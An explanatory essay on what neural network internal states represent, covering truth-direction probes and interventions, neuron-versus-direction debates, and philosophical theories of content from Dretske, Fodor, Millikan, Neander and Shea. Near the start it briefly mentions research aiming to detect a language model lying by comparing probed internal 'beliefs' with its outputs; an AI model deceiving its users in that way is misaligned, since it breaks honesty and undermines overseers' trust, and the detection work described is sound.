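# What a Neural Network's Internal States Are About: Tracking, Functional and Linguistic Accounts of Representation

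## What it means to say that an internal state represents something

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these inner workings, often describe some of those numbers as representations of things such as a place, a board position or a curve in an image. Philosophers of mind have long asked what would make such a description correct of a brain. They want to know how a physical state comes to be about something beyond itself, and what determines which thing it is about. The thing a state is about is called its content.

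Machine-learning engineers have mostly worked without a theory of content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that they use "representation" to mean just an internal encoding that a model can compute with. But people now draw stronger conclusions from calling something a representation. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers' hope of detecting when a model is lying by comparing the "beliefs" they read from its internal states with its output. This can work only if the states are about what the researchers think they are about.

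### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) conclude in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models of sufficient size "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". This is a typical interpretability claim, and explaining what it means requires some technical concepts.

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pre-training), then usually train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards (post-training). The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. The activation serves as a running summary of the text up to that position, and each layer adds to the summary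 and passes it on. In LLaMA-13B, the model behind the online companion to *The Geometry of Truth*, the list is 5,120 numbers long, so each activation can be treated as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space, and researchers often interpret how far a point lies along it as the strength of some property.

To look for truth, Marks and Tegmark wrote short statements to fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. They ran the statements through models of the LLaMA-2 family and recorded the activation over the closing full stop. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation for the true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for the false ones, the candidate direction is the difference between them:

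$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This yields a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off activations:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation for a new statement, $\theta^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ measures (up to scale) how far it lies along the direction, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A result near 1 means "true". The method can work with few labelled examples; *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses fifty to find a similar direction for correctness.

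A successful probe shows that a researcher can read the information, but not that the model's later computation depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation in the middle of a run and observe the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from a run on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark took their truth direction from the second group, which is where a summary of the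 whole claim would be. When they intervened with directions of this kind, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

### Vehicle and content

The phrase "truth direction" names both a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, in this case a line in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, which is truth if the claim is right. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Nobody confuses the two on a map, but people in interpretability often do, because the word "feature" covers both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a well-known paper by Olah and colleagues, who write in one place that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are parts of the network, and in another of neurons "dedicated to recognizing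 dog related features", which are features of things outside it.

Which activations matter and what they are about are separate research questions, and a team can answer the first exactly without being able to answer the second. For this reason, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which moves activation states from one language model into another, uses the distinction to set the scope of its causal claim. A transplanted state might steer the second model well even if no one has established what the state is about.

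The vehicle is harder to find than the phrase "a direction" suggests. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took an axis that separated true from false affirmative sentences in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested it on negated ones. For affirmative sentences, a randomly chosen true one scored above a randomly chosen false one 98.1% of the time. For negated sentences the figure was 7.9%, so the axis usually ranked the false sentence higher. A direction fitted to both kinds of sentence recovered the negated facts at 95.4%. In this model, then, the vehicle looks more like a plane, with truth along one line and the presence of "not" along another. The result also depends on where the activation is read. When Vicidomini left off the full stop and read the activation over the answer word, part of the apparent truth signal turned out to be the identity of that word.

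Vehicles also need not all be of one kind. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, suggests that a single network may contain several kinds, and wants to distinguish the contents of its weights, the connection strengths set by training, from the contents of the activations produced on a particular run. For example, whatever a model has stored about Toronto is in its weights all the time, whereas the truth direction is found in its activations and concerns the sentence it is currently processing.

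### Neurons or directions

An older argument about representational vehicles resumed in 2026. A neuron in a language model is one unit in the middle of a layer, and its output is a single number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as multiplying one fixed vector by that number and adding the result to the running summary. Every neuron therefore has its own direction, but an arbitrary direction, such as the one for truth, is generally a weighted mix of many neurons.

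For some years most of the field preferred directions to individual neurons because, as Anthropic (2023) explained, many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1, for example, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers then trained other models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate those directions.

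The case for neurons has since become much stronger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as those sparse autoencoders learn. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributed the muddled neurons of early vision models to faulty architecture and weak tools. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is a neuron's positive or its negative activations taken alone. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and grants that the percentage depends on the threshold for counting something as "one thing". A month later Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in a related model, which raised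 its prediction loss by only 2.9%, though they also report that some neurons do mix unrelated things. inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, running a version of this test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the number it needs rises about twentyfold.

In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if we judge by what activates it, but only one if we judge by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap judge by output, and find a neuron contributing two unrelated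 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier work mostly judged by input. So part of the disagreement over whether neurons represent single concepts is about whether causes or effects determine what a vehicle is about, and more neuron data won't settle that part. Nor would finding a neat vehicle settle its content, since even if a single neuron fired on exactly the true statements, it would still be an open question whether it was about truth.

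### Information, usefulness, format and use

Saying that an internal state "represents" something can be a weak claim or a strong one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that researchers have in mind when they use the word.

A state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent. That information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze, for example, has no use for the texture of the walls unless it could climb them. The information is in a usable format if something downstream could extract it. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but a simple readout could not recover it without much further processing. The state is used if it affects later processing or behaviour, which may not happen even when the information is relevant and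 easy to decode.

Baker and colleagues use these properties to define three levels of representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be potentially usable, meaning relevant to a goal, suitably formatted, or both. At Level 3, it must actually be used. They do not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. A probe on the truth direction is Level 2 evidence because it shows that a simple linear readout recovers the information, while the swap of Chicago for Toronto is Level 3 evidence.

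A Level 1 concept of representation cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses who reaches to the left of an object that is really to the right. This person's visual states carry just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a Level 1 concept gives no grounds for saying that those states misrepresent it. A Level 1 concept also allows one state to represent several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

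Level 2 is an improvement because it allows a response to count as an error. Suppose the brain's fusiform face area, which responds to faces, responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If the area's task is to find other people, its response to the outlet is an error. But the researcher supplied that task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a dispute about which task is the right one. Even Level 3 can leave it unclear what a state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still argue over what its activity represents. Researchers who intervene on a language model could likewise learn what an internal state does and still disagree about what it represents.

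### What a theory of content has to deliver

A theory of content has to do better than this on four counts.

An account of representation must allow for error. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, the network's activation for it may land on the "true" side of a direction that separates true statements from false ones. That state is wrong if the direction represents truth. But if the direction represents something like "what the text usually asserts", the state is correct and conflicts only with the researcher's labels. On a theory where a state represents whatever causes it, the state could never be wrong, which is roughly what philosophers call the disjunction problem.

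An account of representation must also pick one content among rivals, and the truth direction has several. One is probable text. Marks and Tegmark tested for this with statements whose truth and probability differ. For example, the country that LLaMA-2-70B finds most probable after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Across their negated city statements, truth and the model's probability correlate at −0.63. Another rival is close association, such as the link between "Beijing" and "China", which they think models may represent at an intermediate stage. The rival that is hardest to rule out comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, in which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) interpret "truth" in this line of work as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". The majority of examples is nearly always right on simple facts about capitals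 and countries, so this content and truth agree in almost every case that anyone has examined. They would differ on popular misconceptions.

The theory must say what makes one item in the network the vehicle, whether that item is a neuron, a line, a plane or something spread over several layers. Landau and Keren list this among the things still missing from strong claims about what large models represent. The rest of the theory depends on a precise answer, since nobody can ask whether a state is in error without knowing which state is meant.

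Finally, attributing content has to help explain or predict what the system does. It isn't obvious what content adds, since one could predict every output of a language model from a complete list of its multiplications, without mentioning truth. Williams and colleagues answer that content makes sense of the chain of causes because it connects the inner events with the outside conditions that matter for the task. In practice, the attribution should also lead to correct predictions about new cases. If the direction represents truth, pushing the model's activations along it should change whether the model classifies statements as true, including statements on subjects absent from the probe's training data and sentences with a different grammar.

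### Three senses of "function"

Most theories of content appeal at some point to function, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

A function can be a mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs, like the probe $p$ above. Baker and colleagues use this sense when they write that, at Level 1, any non-constant function of some data represents the data. A function can also be a causal role, meaning what a part does inside a larger system. Tigges and colleagues use this sense when they describe a neuron's "computational functions", which they find by tracing what drives the neuron and how later neurons use its output. Finally, a function can be a purpose, meaning what a part is for. A part keeps its purpose even when it fails, so a heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood. Many philosophers ground purposes in history. On this view, an item's etiological function is to do whatever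 led selection or learning to preserve it.

The truth direction has a function in the first two senses without much argument, since it maps activations to scores and it affects whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE. Whether it has a purpose depends on why training produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a hypothesis. In a collection of news articles they found that two events mentioned in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. Falsehoods cluster, in other words, so a model that registers a false claim early in a passage can better predict what comes next. They then built an artificial world in which each text contains two factual claims, both correct with probability $\rho$ and both random otherwise. With very many possible answers, a model that works out which kind of text it has cuts its average loss on the second claim by

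$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the text is truthful, and it is largest when truthful and random texts are equally common. If real training works similarly, the direction exists because it improved prediction, and improving prediction could count as its purpose. That purpose would set a standard that the state can fail to meet, which neither a mapping nor a causal role does by itself.

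The theories of content that matter for neural networks fall into three families. On a tracking account, a state represents what it carries information about, or what it has the function of carrying information about. On a functional-role account, a state's content depends on its causes, the other states it leads to and the behaviour it produces. On a linguistically grounded account, a model's words or states get their reference from the human use of language from which they derive.

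"Functional" theories of content can disagree about the same network because "function" can mean either purpose, as in teleosemantics, the tracking account on which content depends on what a state was selected to do, or causal role, as in functional-role accounts. Landau and Keren retell Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. The equivalent here would be a random number generator that happened to print the exact weights of a trained language model. The accidental model would contain the same truth direction, and intervening on that direction would have the same effects. If content depends only on causal role inside the system, the direction must have the same content as in the original model, whereas on classical teleosemantics it has none, because nothing selected those weights.

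## Information, correlation and the problem of error

The simplest tracking account holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about, without appealing to purposes. A ringing phone, for example, carries the information that someone has dialled the number. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known version. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) argues that such information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it, and calls it the raw material "out of which minds were manufactured". Interpretability researchers rely on much the same idea when they label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly.

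### Two definitions of carrying information

The usual measure comes from the mathematical theory of communication. If $A$ is the state of some unit and $W$ is some condition in the world, their mutual information is

$$I(A;W)=\sum_{a,w}p(a,w)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,w)}{p(a)\,p(w)}$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 when the two are independent, and 1 when a detector always correctly reports the result of a fair coin toss. It is symmetric, so the weather carries as much information about a barometer as the barometer does about the weather. Nobody thinks the weather represents the barometer, so tracking accounts usually add that the represented condition must be a cause of the state that represents it.

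Dretske thinks that an average is the wrong kind of quantity for content. One can average the amounts of information in two messages, one about a grandmother's stroke and one about a daughter's wedding, but the messages have no average content. Dretske's definition therefore concerns single signals. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ just when

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{while}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1$$

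where $k$ is what the receiver already knows.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty rather than a probability of, say, 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make each of two facts 91% likely, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that both facts hold. Second, information could be lost in copying. A copy could be 91% reliable about an original, and a second copy 91% reliable about the first, while the second copy was less than 90% reliable about the original. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would weaken the link between information and knowledge, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white does not know that it is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one fatal to the plan. Another worry is that almost nothing is ever certain.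 Dretske replies that we judge every instrument against conditions we hold fixed, such as the stiffness of the spring in a voltmeter.

This definition rules out false information, but beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief needs something besides information.

### The disjunction problem in numbers

A standard example of error is someone who looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. Suppose a unit in an image network fires on 380 of 400 pictures of horses, 60 of 100 pictures of cows at night and 10 of 500 other pictures. We would naturally say that the unit detects horses and sometimes makes mistakes, mostly with cows at night.

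Before anyone looks at the unit, there are 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether a given picture shows a horse. The unit fires on 450 pictures, 380 of them horses, and in those cases 0.624 bits remain. It stays silent on 550, of which 20 are horses, and then 0.225 bits remain. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the information about "horse":

$$0.971-(0.45\times0.624+0.55\times0.225)\approx0.57\text{ bits}$$

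The same steps for "horse or cow at night" give

$$1.000-(0.45\times0.154+0.55\times0.497)\approx0.66\text{ bits}$$

| Candidate content | Information (bits) | Wrong firings | Missed cases | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.57 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.66 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Cow at night | 0.01 | 390 | 40 | 430 |

If a state represents whatever it carries most information about, this unit represents "horse or cow at night", so all 60 of its firings on cows count as correct. The measure favours the content under which the unit makes fewer mistakes.

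*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) gave this argument its best-known form. Suppose things of kind A cause most occurrences of a symbol and things of kind B cause the rest. We would like to call the rest false. But the symbol correlates better with "A or B" than with either kind alone, so if correlation fixes content, the symbol means "A or B" and the rest are true. Fodor observes that correlations can be more or less reliable but cannot be incorrect.

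Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality* that whether Fodor's premise holds depends on what "correlates better" means. If it means that the content is more probable given the state, Fodor is right in every such case, because a disjunction of two exclusive possibilities is more probable than either alone as long as both sometimes occur. Here the disjunction has a probability of 98% and "horse" has 84%. If it means that the content has higher mutual information with the state, either content can correlate better. Had the unit fired on only 44 of the cows, "horse" would have scored higher, by 0.611 bits to 0.609, but with 45 the disjunction scores higher, by 0.612 to 0.608. This hardly solves the problem of error, because it would mean that a unit that fires on 44 cows is wrong about all of them, while a unit that fires on 45 is wrong about none.

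Dretske's stricter condition, which requires certainty, also leaves no room for error. When the unit fires, it isn't certain that the picture shows a horse, or even that it shows a horse or a cow at night, so the unit carries neither piece of information. The firing makes it certain only that the picture shows a horse, a cow at night or one of the other things that set the unit off, and the unit can't be wrong about that.

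### Training periods and normal conditions

Dretske explains error by appealing to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

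Fodor objects that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it. This objection is weaker against a network whose weights engineers freeze on a known date, but his main objection still applies in full. Suppose the horse unit's training set contained no cows at night. If one had appeared near the end of training, the unit would presumably have fired, as it does now. So once we count what would have happened in training as well as what did, training linked the unit to "horse or cow at night".

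Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. Fodor replies that the teacher's intentions would then fix the content, whereas the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing any. In a neural network, an automatic error signal with no intentions corrects mistakes, but people chose the labels or text used to compute it. Theories that ground content in selection therefore have to show that the signal can supply a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on those people's intentions.

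Other causal theorists count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. If daylight is normal, cows seen at night don't count. Fodor accepts this for thermometers, because we know what a thermometer is for and can say when a reading is wrong. But the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body heat, and nothing about the coin makes one of these its content and the other a background condition. Nor does the proposal show that a unit that means "horse" by day also means "horse" at night, when it might mean "horse or cow".

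### Long causal chains

A horse affects the unit only through light, a camera, pixel values and the network's earlier layers. A theory of content has to explain why the unit represents the horse and not one of these intermediate stages. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Defining content by information makes it worse, because the pixels completely determine whether the unit fires. The unit therefore carries 0.99 bits about whether a picture's pixels belong to the set that triggers it, which is the most that a unit firing 45% of the time can carry about anything. It carries only 0.57 bits about horses. If the unit represents whatever it carries the most information about, then it represents a pattern of pixels rather than a horse.

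Roche and Sober examined eight theories that fix content by probabilities alone, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some can handle disjunctions and some can handle long causal chains, but none can handle both. Two of the theories illustrate why. One picks the content that is most probable given the state. It can select the horse from the middle of a causal chain, but it always ranks a disjunction above its parts. The other picks the content that makes the state most probable. In the example, it ranks "horse" above the disjunction, because the state's probability is 95% given a horse and 88% given the disjunction. But it always ranks a nearer cause above a farther one when the farther cause makes no difference to the state's probability once the nearer one is fixed.

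Roche and Sober also tried a theory based on mutual information, which failed on long chains. They found one measure that passes both tests. It subtracts the square of a content's prior probability from the square of its probability given the state, but they see no good reason for squaring the probabilities. The measure also fails if both horses and cows at night make firing more likely, as they do here.

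The chain is even longer in a language model, because horses affect it only through what people have written about them. Its internal states will therefore tend to carry more information about text than about horses.

### Absent and non-existent things

People can think of a dog when no dog is nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may bring a dog to mind. A causal theory must then explain why the thought's content does not include the question. A model that reads only text always raises this problem, because its prompts may contain the word "dog" but never a dog.

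Informational accounts have more trouble explaining how a system can represent things that never exist. Children have beliefs about Santa Claus, but "Santa is present" is always false. Because its value never varies, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so it shares zero bits of information with every state of every system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways a causal theory could explain thoughts about things that don't exist. The first appeals to laws instead of actual causes, since it might be a law that unicorns cause thoughts of unicorns even if there are none. This doesn't explain thoughts about a supposed individual, such as the planet Vulcan, because laws relate properties, not individuals. The second builds the thought from parts, so that a unicorn thought combines representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them. Researchers can test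 this in a network by checking whether its unicorn state is composed of its horse and horn states. But the theory must still explain how the parts get their meanings, such as why the horse representation means "horse".

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor later proposed a repair. The idea is that cows at night set off the horse symbol only because horses do, whereas horses would set it off even if cows did not. In the encyclopedia's statement, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

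1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing them, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the first link would at once break the others.

The third condition rules out cases such as Pavlov's dogs, where salivation does not mean food even though a bell came to cause it only because food already did.

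The counts of 380, 60 and 10 can't show whether the horse unit meets these conditions, because they don't record what would happen if a link broke. Suppose the unit responds to a large four-legged outline. Engineers could break the cow link alone by training the network to suppress the unit when it detects horns. If they deleted the outline detector to break the horse link, the cow link would break too. So far, the cow link depends on the horse link but not the reverse, so the unit means "horse".

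The answer changes if the unit is wired differently. Suppose horses activate it through a mane detector, and cows at night activate it through a detector for pale patches in the dark. If the mane detector were deleted, the unit would stop firing on horses but still fire on cows at night. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the law supposed to fix content generally relies partly on a mechanism that the other laws don't share, so one can remove that law without removing the others.

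The distality problem also returns. If horses changed their appearance, they would no longer trigger the unit, but the old pixel patterns still would. If only one pattern connected horses to the unit, removing that pattern's effect would also break the horse link. The horse link would then depend on the pattern link but not the reverse, so under Fodor's conditions the unit would represent the pattern. If many patterns connected horses to the unit, there would be no single link on which all the others depended, and the conditions would assign the unit no content.

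The encyclopedia reports another objection, from Adams and Aizawa. A well-placed microelectrode could cause almost any brain event, regardless of what dogs or horses do. In people this is mostly hypothetical, but interpretability researchers routinely set a unit's value directly, and their ability to do so doesn't depend on horses. If setting the value counts as a cause under the second condition, no unit they can set this way has content. Fodor could exclude such causes, but he would need a reason that doesn't already assume what the unit means. Asymmetric dependence still improves on counting in one respect, because it implies that two units with identical firing records can differ in content and specifies interventions that would reveal the difference.

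### Error in interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve on the forum LessWrong, brought the problem to interpretability researchers. John imagines a network whose activation vector for the concept of a horse sometimes activates when no horse is present. For example, a network that cleans up images might turn a noisy picture of a cow at night into a picture of a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that activates if and only if a horse is present will then miss the real horse vector, or will find it and conclude that it responds to a mixture of unrelated things. If this happens often, some neurons that researchers have classified as representing several things represent only one and sometimes activate in error.

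Steve adds that the standard of error must be the system's own. A classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat is wrong by our standard, because we wanted it to pick out cats. A language model that outputs "the earth is flat" is wrong in the way Wikipedia can be wrong, which depends on the people who read it. By its own standard, the model may be predicting the next token well. John and Steve suggest asking what training optimised a vector to do, though John is not convinced this is the right approach.

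One reply in the comments explains error without appealing to purposes. On this view, firing on a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. The system is wrong if it confidently expects a horse, but if it gives even odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, the state may simply mean "horse or cow at night". The test applies directly to the image-cleaning network, since its restored picture can be compared with a clear photograph of the same animal.

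This improves on counting firings because it takes into account what a state leads the system to predict. But it requires predictions that can themselves be wrong, so the problem of explaining error recurs with each state until we reach an output that can be checked. In a language model, that output is a prediction of the next token, which can be checked against the actual text. A state that helped the model predict a popular misconception would therefore count as correct.

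Another commenter warns that an apparent error in the model may be a fault in the measuring tool. Suppose a sparse autoencoder extracts a "cat" feature that also activates on raccoons. The model's cat detector may itself respond to raccoons, or the autoencoder's training objective may have produced a feature that only roughly matches the detector. Even if the detector is wrong, later parts of the network might correct the error, in which case the model as a whole doesn't make it.

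The same check applies to the horse unit, if researchers found it with a tool of this kind. Before they debate whether its 60 firings on cows are mistakes, they should find out how the rest of the network treats those pictures. If the network labels 50 of them "cow", they still have to work out whether it corrected the unit's error or whether their tool never isolated the network's horse detector.

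## What a state was selected to do

Suppose the thousand pictures in the horse example were the network's training set, and only the 400 pictures of horses were labelled "horse". Whenever the unit fired on a cow at night, it pushed the network towards a wrong answer, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make that answer less likely. So training kept the unit because of its 380 firings on horses and despite its 60 firings on cows. This difference does not affect measures of correlation, but it is decisive according to teleosemantics, because a state's content depends on the effects that explain why the state is still there.

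### From selection to error

The argument starts with biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because it helped animals with hearts survive, while the noise is a side effect that made no difference to their survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the philosopher Karen Neander's stricter version. An organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused the genes for that organ to be selected.

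An organ keeps this kind of function even when it can't perform it. A stopped heart is still for pumping blood, because its function depends on its history and not on what it does now. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* makes a similar point about devices that some other mechanism produces. If that mechanism was working in abnormal conditions, the device may be unable to do what it is for. None of this implies that anyone ought to do anything.

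Misrepresentation is a special case of this kind of failure. To allow for error, Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can keep that function even when it fails to perform it, and in those cases it misrepresents. On this account, the horse unit's 60 firings on cows can be errors even though they happened during training.

This also answers Fodor's objection that the unit would have fired on a cow at night even if the training set had contained no such cows. A firing that never happened cannot be part of why training kept the unit.

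The hard part is saying which function a state has. Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held above the bacterium can lead it up to its death. The magnets have then misled the bacterium if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. The bacteria's history seems to support both descriptions, since they reached the sediment by following the magnetic field.

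Selection usually works through a chain of effects. In Neander's example, a new shape of haemoglobin spreads among antelopes because it increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them climb higher to better summer pasture, so more of them survive. Every link helps to explain why the new shape spread. The main teleosemantic theories disagree about which link determines a state's content.

### Millikan, Neander and Shea

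Millikan looks at how a system uses the state. On her theory, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap represents whatever it had to correspond to on past occasions for diving to help beavers survive, which is danger at that place and time. Most slaps may be false alarms and the slap can still represent danger, as long as it was right often enough for beavers to benefit. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way. The monkeys run into trees at one call and look up at another, so the first call is true when running into a tree is the right thing to do, which is when a leopard is near.

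Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to with that state. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if the system has it, so a state cannot represent a property that makes no difference to whether the system produces that state. Neander adds a condition to deal with long causal chains. An eye responds to a red berry by responding to the light from the berry. Selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the berry, and not the other way round, so the state represents the berry's colour.

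The third theory does not rely on producers and consumers, which are hard to identify in a brain where most parts feed into many others. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from a task that the whole system performs. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A flower that closes only when the temperature drops would fail this condition, but one that also closes when the light fades would pass. Second, natural selection must have favoured the outcome, the system must have learned it from feedback, or it must have helped the individual organism stay alive. Deliberate design can also meet the second condition, but Shea sets it aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

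Shea starts with a task function and asks which correlations between internal states and outside conditions explain how the system succeeds at the task. The explanation must be direct, so a correlation that helps only because of some further correlation doesn't determine a state's content.

### What the frog's state represents

The standard test case is a frog that catches flies with its tongue. *The frog's eye*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, describes cells that respond strongly to a small dark object moving intermittently against its background. The scientists who studied these cells in 1959 likened them to "bug detectors". Philosophers simplify the biology and imagine that when one of these cells fires, the tongue shoots out to a particular spot. The frog also snaps at a dark pellet on the end of a wire.

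On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the system that moves the tongue, whose function is to feed the frog. It succeeded in the past when the cell fired while food was at the right spot, so the firing represents food there. On Neander's theory, the firing represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value.

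Shea takes the task to be catching a fly at that spot. The firing correlates more closely with a pattern of light on the retina than with flies, but the light pattern helps explain the catch only because it correlates with flies. The content isn't "small black thing" either, because being small and black doesn't nourish the frog. "Something worth eating" is too broad, because the frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey. That leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and Shea sees no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish them.

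The three theories give different verdicts on the same snaps:

| What sets off the cell | Millikan: food | Neander: small dark moving thing | Shea: fly or flying food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible dark grub crawling past | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A pellet on a wire | Error | Correct | Error |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | Error | Error | Error |

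All three theories are compatible with the same predictions about when the frog will snap, since that depends on its wiring. They differ on when its visual states are wrong. If a healthy frog were moved to a pond where dark seeds drift past all day, it would go hungry. On Neander's theory its visual states would still be correct. On the other two theories they would be wrong most of the time, which would explain the hunger. Shea uses a case of this kind against Neander. Neander defends the theory by arguing that scientists who study vision want to explain how an animal tells things apart, and that their theories normally have the brain represent an object's surface features before its deeper ones.

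To predict how the frog will fail in a new environment, we need to know both what the cell responds to and what the frog needs, because the failures will occur where the two differ. The frog's need for food explains why responding to seeds is a mistake, and the cell's response to small dark moving things lets us predict which inedible things will fool the frog.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to separate what causes a state from what the state was selected to do. A mutation gives some kimu a state that responds to red, which they enjoy, so they climb hills to see it. The mutation spreads only because climbing happens to keep them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorfs, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, since a red flag planted among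 the snorfs would draw the kimu straight to them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. The flag example doesn't settle the dispute, because Pietroski can describe the kimu as correctly seeing red, while Millikan can describe them as making a fatal mistake about snorfs.

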